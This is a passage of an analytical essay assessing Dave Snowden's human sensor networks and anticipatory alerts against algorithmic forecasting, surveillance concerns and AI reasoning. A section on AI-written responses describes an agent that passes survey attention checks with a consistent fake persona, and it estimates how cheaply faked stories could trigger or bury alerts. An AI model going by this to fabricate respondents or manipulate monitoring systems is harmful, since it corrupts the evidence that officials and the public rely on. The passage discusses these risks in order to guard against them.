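Some invented numbers illustrate the hospital example. Of 10,000 discharges, 2% are premature. The alert catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Doctors then receive 140 true alerts and 980 false ones, so one in eight alerts is right.

Suppose that a second check costs *c*, and that it averts a harm *H* whenever the discharge really was premature. Checking a flagged patient is then worthwhile if

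0.125 × *H* > *c*,

which means that the harm must be more than eight times the cost of the check. If the check finds the problem only half the time, the harm must be more than sixteen times the cost.

The alert also misses 60 premature discharges among the 8,880 patients it does not flag, or one in 148. If the harm of a premature discharge is more than 148 times the cost of a check, the hospital should check every patient, flagged or not. The alert is useful between the two limits, where checking is worthwhile for the flagged patients but not for the others.

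This calculation treats each alert as separate, but false alerts also change how people respond to later ones. In their chapter of *Thinking about the Future*, Snowden, Klein and their co-authors warn that exposure to irrelevant information makes people less sensitive to relevant information. A doctor who gets seven false alerts for every true one may start to click past them all, so a hospital might do better with a stricter alert that catches fewer cases but that doctors still take seriously.

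### Is plausibility different from probability?

In *Anticipatory alert*, Snowden writes that attention should depend on the plausibility of a change, "not the possibility or the probability". He is right to reject possibility as a test, since almost anything is possible and nobody can attend to everything. But it is much harder to see how he can do without probability.

Snowden's own examples involve probability. In the later 2014 post, he says that cancer detection may allow a high tolerance for false positives, and that the tolerance changes for major investment decisions. This is the same reasoning as the hospital calculation, without the numbers. A doctor who would order a second check only if the harm were more than 20 times the cost is acting as though the chance of a problem were 5%, even if she has never thought of a number. Snowden also wants to know which "propensities" can be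 known, and within what range of certainty. He says he is hinting at the philosopher Karl Popper, whose propensity theory is an account of what probabilities are, though he does not want a firm link.

Part of the distinction survives, because a probability has to be the probability of some event, and in the cases Snowden cares about most, nobody has thought of the event. Suppose a transport manager reads five odd stories from the same depot. She can judge that they fit together and need explaining without being able to list the possible explanations, let alone assign them probabilities. She also doesn't need a precise figure to decide whether to visit. If a visit takes one working day and the trouble it might prevent would use up a year of working days, any chance above about 0.4% justifies the trip.

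But she is still judging how likely the visit is to turn up something worth knowing, so plausibility, on this reading, is a rough estimate of that probability. Snowden could accept this without giving up anything important, because it does not require him to forecast what the system will do.

### How to score an alert that names no event

Anyone can check a forecast of rain by waiting a day. An alert that names no event is harder to check, because its supporters can count almost any later trouble as confirmation and, if there is no trouble, say that somebody acted in time. That second claim will sometimes be true, since a social worker who stays and asks more questions may prevent the harm that would have proved the alert correct.

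An organisation can get round this by scoring what people find when they check a case. Before sending any alerts, it decides how thorough the check should be and what counts as a useful finding, for example that the doctor changes the discharge plan. It then mixes in some randomly chosen cases without telling the checkers which are which. In the invented hospital, a perfect second check would find a premature discharge in 2% of the random cases and 12.5% of the flagged ones. If the two rates were the same, the alert would be useless, however many successes its supporters could point to. Random checks of unflagged patients would also show how much the alert misses.

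Alerts for rare events are harder to test. If only one depot in a thousand has serious trouble, the organisation may need years of random visits to find a single case. It would have to judge alerts by lesser problems, such as an unreported safety fault, and hope that alerts which are good at finding these are also good at finding large ones.

By his own standards, Snowden should want such tests. In the Amplifying Cognition interview, he complains that psychologists cannot replicate most of their original experiments. He says that without experiments third parties can replicate, the best one has is "explanatory power".

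### Anticipatory audit

Snowden wrote *Anticipatory alert* after a meeting with a Singapore government agency. In it he applies the idea to people who might break the rules, which he calls anticipatory audit. In law enforcement, this means bringing enforcement into the system before it is needed, instead of after something bad has happened. He denies that this is the Big Brother surveillance that concerned his namesake Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents about American mass surveillance a year earlier. He also rejects a comparison with *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed.

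One of Snowden's examples, a project in New Zealand, is fairly benign. The sensor mechanisms indicated that peer pressure mattered more than fear of detection, so the project helped professional associations with accounting and tax planning. Helping a group in this way did not require anyone to single out a likely cheat.

But an audit that identifies individuals is surveillance, whatever its purpose, even if it doesn't predict crimes. Friedman and Citron (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, describe how American police agencies acquire personal data in bulk, which they call indiscriminate because the agencies have no reason to suspect the people concerned. An agency that looks for transgressors before they transgress has the same problem.

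False alerts also do far more damage here than in a hospital. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people in a population of a million are planning an attack, and that a trigger catches seven of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. The police would have to look closely at about 10,000 innocent people, or more than 1,400 for every plotter caught. A patient loses an hour to an unnecessary check, but a person who draws police attention may lose a job or a visa. Any calculation of whether the alert is worthwhile has to include this harm, although it does not fall on the agency.

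An anticipatory trigger is a modest prediction because it doesn't specify what will happen, but this also makes it hard to contest. Someone an official has merely decided to watch has no accusation, such as fraud, to answer with evidence, and may never find out about the decision. *What harms may come?*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, observes that this kind of tracking and sorting often goes unnoticed until the harm comes to light. Scrutiny can also appear to confirm the original suspicion. Officials who watch one man closely will find more minor offences than they find among his neighbours, and if those offences are used to retrain the classifier, it will flag more people like him.

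An agency could avoid much of this by following the New Zealand example, where alerts are about groups or practices and the response is help. Some alerts, like the social worker's, have to be about a particular person or family. The agency could use these to ask further questions but not to impose a penalty, and could delete them if it finds nothing.

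## How the approach compares with algorithmic forecasting and monitoring

Snowden accepts automated monitoring but gives it a limited role. He wants people to record and interpret what they observe at the start of the process and to decide what to do at the end, with technology in between. In the European Commission's field guide, he and Rancati call social media monitoring and data analysis necessary but insufficient. They warn that algorithms can create anything that algorithms can interpret. They also criticize opinion polls because they capture surface answers and can be gamed.

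Suppose a housing ministry wants to know whether anger over rents is growing. Software can count angry posts within minutes, but it misses tenants who never post, and a few hundred automated accounts could fake the anger. A poll reaches the quieter tenants but covers only the questions the ministry thought to ask. In a human sensor network, tenants can also raise issues the ministry didn't anticipate.

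The criticisms are fair, but a good poll can estimate how common a view is with a known margin of error, which most sensor networks can't do because they rely on volunteers. If the ministry polled a random sample of 1,000 tenants, the margin would be about three percentage points. On its home page, *Making Sense of Complexity*, the Cynefin Company claims that SenseMaker reveals what surveys and dashboards often miss. That is plausible, but establishing it would require a side-by-side trial on the same population.

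### Abduction and AI

Snowden would not leave detection to AI, mainly because he thinks machines are incapable of abduction, which means inferring a plausible explanation from sparse clues. A mechanic who hears a rattle and guesses that a heat shield has come loose is reasoning abductively. Induction generalises from many past cases. In his 2023 interview with Amplifying Cognition, Snowden calls abduction a logic of hunches and says it lets people reach new insights without training data. He has kept to this view. A slide in *RSGT2026 Dave Snowden Keynote* (2026) reads "Abduction is how humans reason; computers are inductive", and a post on the Cynefin Company's blog describes AI as inductive "almost by definition".

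This argument is weak because how a system learned doesn't settle what it can do. A program trained on old material can still combine it in ways that nobody has tried. Medical diagnosis is a textbook case of abduction, and *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a test of a system that had to ask questions and order tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases it was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Machines can also find answers that people don't already have. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper by one of its models that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), the model built a counterexample,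 and a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, reaches a similar conclusion from cognitive science and disputes the assumption that humans understand while machines only match patterns. Whatever one calls the process, machines can now produce good explanations from limited clues.

Only some of this carries over to noticing social change. The diagnostic system was given a patient to diagnose, and the mathematical model was given a problem to solve. A transport manager with five odd stories from one depot doesn't know whether there is anything to explain. A mathematician can also check a proof, and a doctor can often confirm a diagnosis, but a theory about why drivers are resentful may have no decisive test.

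Snowden recognises this difficulty in people and calls it the problem of abduction. If three colleagues each have a different hunch, it is unclear which of them is right. He also concedes that people's talent for making unexpected connections makes them prone to conspiracy theories. His solution is to run a three-minute mass situational assessment across the whole workforce, then talk to the minority who saw something different. This finds hunches that hierarchy would otherwise suppress, but it doesn't show which are correct. An AI system that can produce fifty explanations in a minute makes choosing among them harder.

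A better argument for people is that they have access to knowledge that algorithms lack. *The differences between how LLMs and humans learn*, onlydeadfish's summary of a podcast featuring Snowden, stresses tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never write down. A nurse may notice that a ward has become worryingly quiet. If she tells nobody and the hospital has no record of it, an algorithm can't find it in the hospital's files, however well it reasons. Once she records it, though, a machine may be as good as a manager at suggesting what it means.

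In the keynote slides, Snowden also calls for "disintermediation", the removal of interpretative layers between the source and the decision-maker. He therefore has good reason to be wary of the most obvious use of a language model, summarising thousands of stories for a busy minister. Unless someone asks for the exceptions, the summary will mostly describe the typical story. Snowden accuses middle managers of the same kind of filtering. A model that points the minister to twenty unusual stories in their original wording would avoid much of this problem.

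The Cynefin Company's *Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable*, a newsletter circulating in March 2026, divides work between people and machines by Cynefin domain. It assigns routine work in the clear domain to machines, while people set the rules and watch for drift. In the complicated domain, experts lead and use machines for analysis. In the complex domain, machines may help to detect patterns after people have run experiments, but "cannot create meaning". In the chaotic domain, people must act before there is anything to analyse.

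This is stricter than Snowden's own plans, since his anticipatory triggers rely on a classifier to find patterns before anyone has intervened. Meaning also matters less for detection than for deciding what to do; a smoke detector, for example, is useful without any understanding of why fire is bad.

Snowden also worries that people who use AI lose the capacity for judgment, especially moral judgment. He told HappySignals that the evidence for this was strong, though the published interview cites none. If he is right, better machines make the problem worse, because officials have little reason to practise checking a system that is nearly always correct.

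### What forecasters can predict

Compared with arguments about reasoning, forecasting tournaments more directly test the claim that complex social systems are unpredictable. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems and people for probabilities on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. The questions come from prediction markets and from regularly updated data series, including economic statistics and counts of conflict events.

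The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Roughly speaking, the superforecasters did as well as someone who is 91% sure each time and right 91% of the time, and the model as well as someone for whom both figures are 89%. The model had already overtaken the general public. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the remaining gap has probably narrowed or closed.

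Statistical models also give some warning of armed conflict, but their overall accuracy can overstate their usefulness because countries tend to remain at war or at peace. If one peaceful country in a hundred enters conflict each year, a model that always predicts peace is right 99% of the time but useless for prevention. Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, therefore concentrated on outbreaks in countries without recent fighting. They used software to sort more than four million newspaper articles by topic and fed the topics into a statistical model. The news improved forecasts in these hard cases, where a country's history of conflict offers little help.

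*Lessons from an Escalation Prediction Competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes a competition in which research teams forecast changes in violence in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. A combination of the teams' models did better than the average individual model. This supports Snowden's belief in diverse observers, although the models were combined to produce the kind of forecast he distrusts.

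These results are strong evidence against any general rejection of prediction. Elections, markets and civil wars are complex by Snowden's definition, yet forecasters beat guesswork on them. Snowden doesn't always reject prediction either. He told HappySignals that people can start to use it once experiments or simulations have revealed patterns. His estuarine mapping method charts how much energy and time each possible change would take. He told Amplifying Cognition that it shows what is "likely to happen next", which is a forecast that someone could score for accuracy.

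The results cover only events that someone thought to ask about. Someone wrote every tournament question, or the template for it, and the conflict models predict a quantity that researchers chose in advance. A forecaster in 1972 could have had an excellent Brier score without being asked about an oil embargo. AI can reduce this problem because it can easily write thousands of questions, including some about things no official had considered. But it will still write too few questions about matters that have left no trace in its data.

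Forecasts can also change the events they describe. In writing on AI in crises, Comes (2026) observes that AI systems help people understand complex systems but also shape the informational and social environments through which people understand events. A forecast may lead people to prevent the harm it predicts, so that it turns out to be wrong. It may also cause harm. If a government publishes a forecast of unrest, for example, shopkeepers may close early and frighten other people. Alerts from a human network can have the same effects, so both kinds of warning need careful evaluation, and these effects are not a reason to prefer human networks.

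Some evidence also suggests that Snowden applies the rule of independence too broadly. In the HappySignals interview he gives three conditions for the wisdom of crowds: people need tacit knowledge of the field, they must not talk to one another, and they must have no personal stake. But Mellers and colleagues (2014) found in a large geopolitical tournament that forecasters who worked in teams and shared information were more accurate than those who worked alone. That finding is compatible with having members answer separately and discuss the reports afterwards. The third condition is harder to meet, because the people best placed to notice trouble in a workplace are its employees, who have a stake in the outcome.

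### Other ways of finding weak signals

Horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change, is the closest alternative to a sensor network because it also looks beyond an existing list of questions. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle et al., 2020) reviews manual methods, in which people search for and nominate items, and semi-automated methods, in which software collects and filters material before people judge it. The semi-automated methods already have much of the structure Snowden wants, but they usually rely on experts to interpret the material rather than on the people who experienced the events.

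Many scanning exercises use the Delphi method, in which participants rate items anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. One such study in 2025 drew on 790 respondents in 132 countries and reduced about 1,200 items to 20. It averaged only six respondents per country, too few to show what was changing in any one place.

The reduction also risks losing weak signals. If organisers cut a list by average rating, an item that 5% of participants rate at ten and everyone else rates at two averages 2.4, which ranks it below an item that everyone rates at three. The minority may have seen something real, and SenseMaker's map of outliers would keep their view visible. Somebody still has to cut 1,200 items to a number a minister can read, such as 20. A Delphi study could reserve a few places on its final list for the items with the most divided ratings.

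Singapore, which paid for some of Snowden's early work, combines these methods. The Centre for Strategic Futures, the foresight unit in the Prime Minister's Office, uses a toolkit called Scenario Planning Plus, which keeps scenario planning at the core and adds tools for weak signals and unlikely shocks, including the Cynefin framework. Snowden, by contrast, told Amplifying Cognition that estuarine mapping and anticipatory triggers "start to replace scenario planning", which he thinks relies too much on the past. That objection largely applies to his triggers too, because they also draw on past cases.

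### AI-written responses

Doyle and Smith's claim that citizen networks produce data that cannot be faked was already too strong in 2021, and language models have made it much harder to defend. Sean Westwood's *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (PNAS, 2025) describes an AI agent he built to take online surveys. He gave it an invented person's age, education and other traits, and it stored its earlier answers to stay consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, could have flipped the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 American election.

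Honest respondents cause a different problem when they use language models to help answer open-ended questions. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report that 34% of participants on an online research platform said they had done so. In a separate comparison, the researchers found that text written by the models was more uniform and more positive than text people had written before ChatGPT existed.

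Both studies tested surveys, not SenseMaker, and neither measured how often people fake micro-narratives. Still, an agent that can write plausible answers and keep a persona consistent should be able to write a short story and place a dot in a triangle. Scales with no right answer give little protection, because no answer is wrong enough to reveal a fake. In the earlier example, where six outlying stories in one region set off an alert, an attacker would need six fakes, costing perhaps 30 cents at Westwood's price. Someone who wanted to hide a real problem could instead set off so many alerts that officials stopped reading them.

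The uniformity that Zhang and colleagues found may harm early warning more than fraud does. If a worker asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint, the chatbot could remove the unusual detail that made the complaint worth reading.

A network's exposure to AI-generated reports depends mainly on how it recruits members and collects their reports. It is hard to use a chatbot to fool an interviewer who sits opposite a refugee and records her voice, but easy to submit generated text through an open web link. Snowden advised on Amplifying Cognition that data should be accurate when it enters a system, instead of relying on algorithms to sort true from false afterwards. This is sound advice, and it favours networks of known members. He also said that his company was testing how well employees can tell real data from AI-generated data. A network could run such a test on its own members' reports, provided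 that it didn't assume people would pass.

### Combining people and machines

| | Human sensor network | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to consult, if the network already exists; much longer to build | Continuous |
| Coverage | Things people see but never publish, wherever there are members | Vast amounts of text and data, but only what leaves a digital record |
| Cost | Rises with every person and every consultation | Often high to build, low for each extra item |
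| Novelty | Members can report what nobody asked about | Can flag odd data and suggest explanations; forecasts answer set questions |
| Manipulation | Pressure from superiors, invented stories, AI-written responses | Fake accounts, and text designed to set off or evade the system |
| Accountability | Members can explain what they saw, unless they are anonymous | Operators can log every input and output, but reasons may be hard to establish |

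Snowden's weakest argument concerns resource use. According to HappySignals, he calls large language models the biggest contributor to global warming at the moment, which is far from true. For most governments, the main expense will be people's time, and consulting 5,000 network members for three minutes each takes 250 hours.

The strongest reason to combine monitoring software with a human sensor network is that they fail in different ways. If the software detects 60% of important changes, the network detects 50%, and their misses are independent, together they detect 80%. The gain is smaller if the network's members get their information from the same social media that the software monitors, and false alarms from the two sources add up. An organisation could act only when both detect a change, but with independent misses it would then catch only 30% of important changes. Requiring agreement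 makes sense before an expensive or intrusive response, but not before a phone call.

If software detects something odd in a district, officials should ask the network an open question about life there without mentioning what the software found, because members who know the finding will tend to confirm it. Officials can then read the original stories, with a named person responsible for the decision.

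Information can also flow from the network to the forecasters. When several odd stories arrive from the same depot, an analyst can turn them into dated questions, such as whether more than ten drivers will resign by the end of March, and ask skilled forecasters and AI systems to estimate the probabilities. Nobody would have asked these questions without the stories. In April, the analyst can check the forecasts against the number of resignations.
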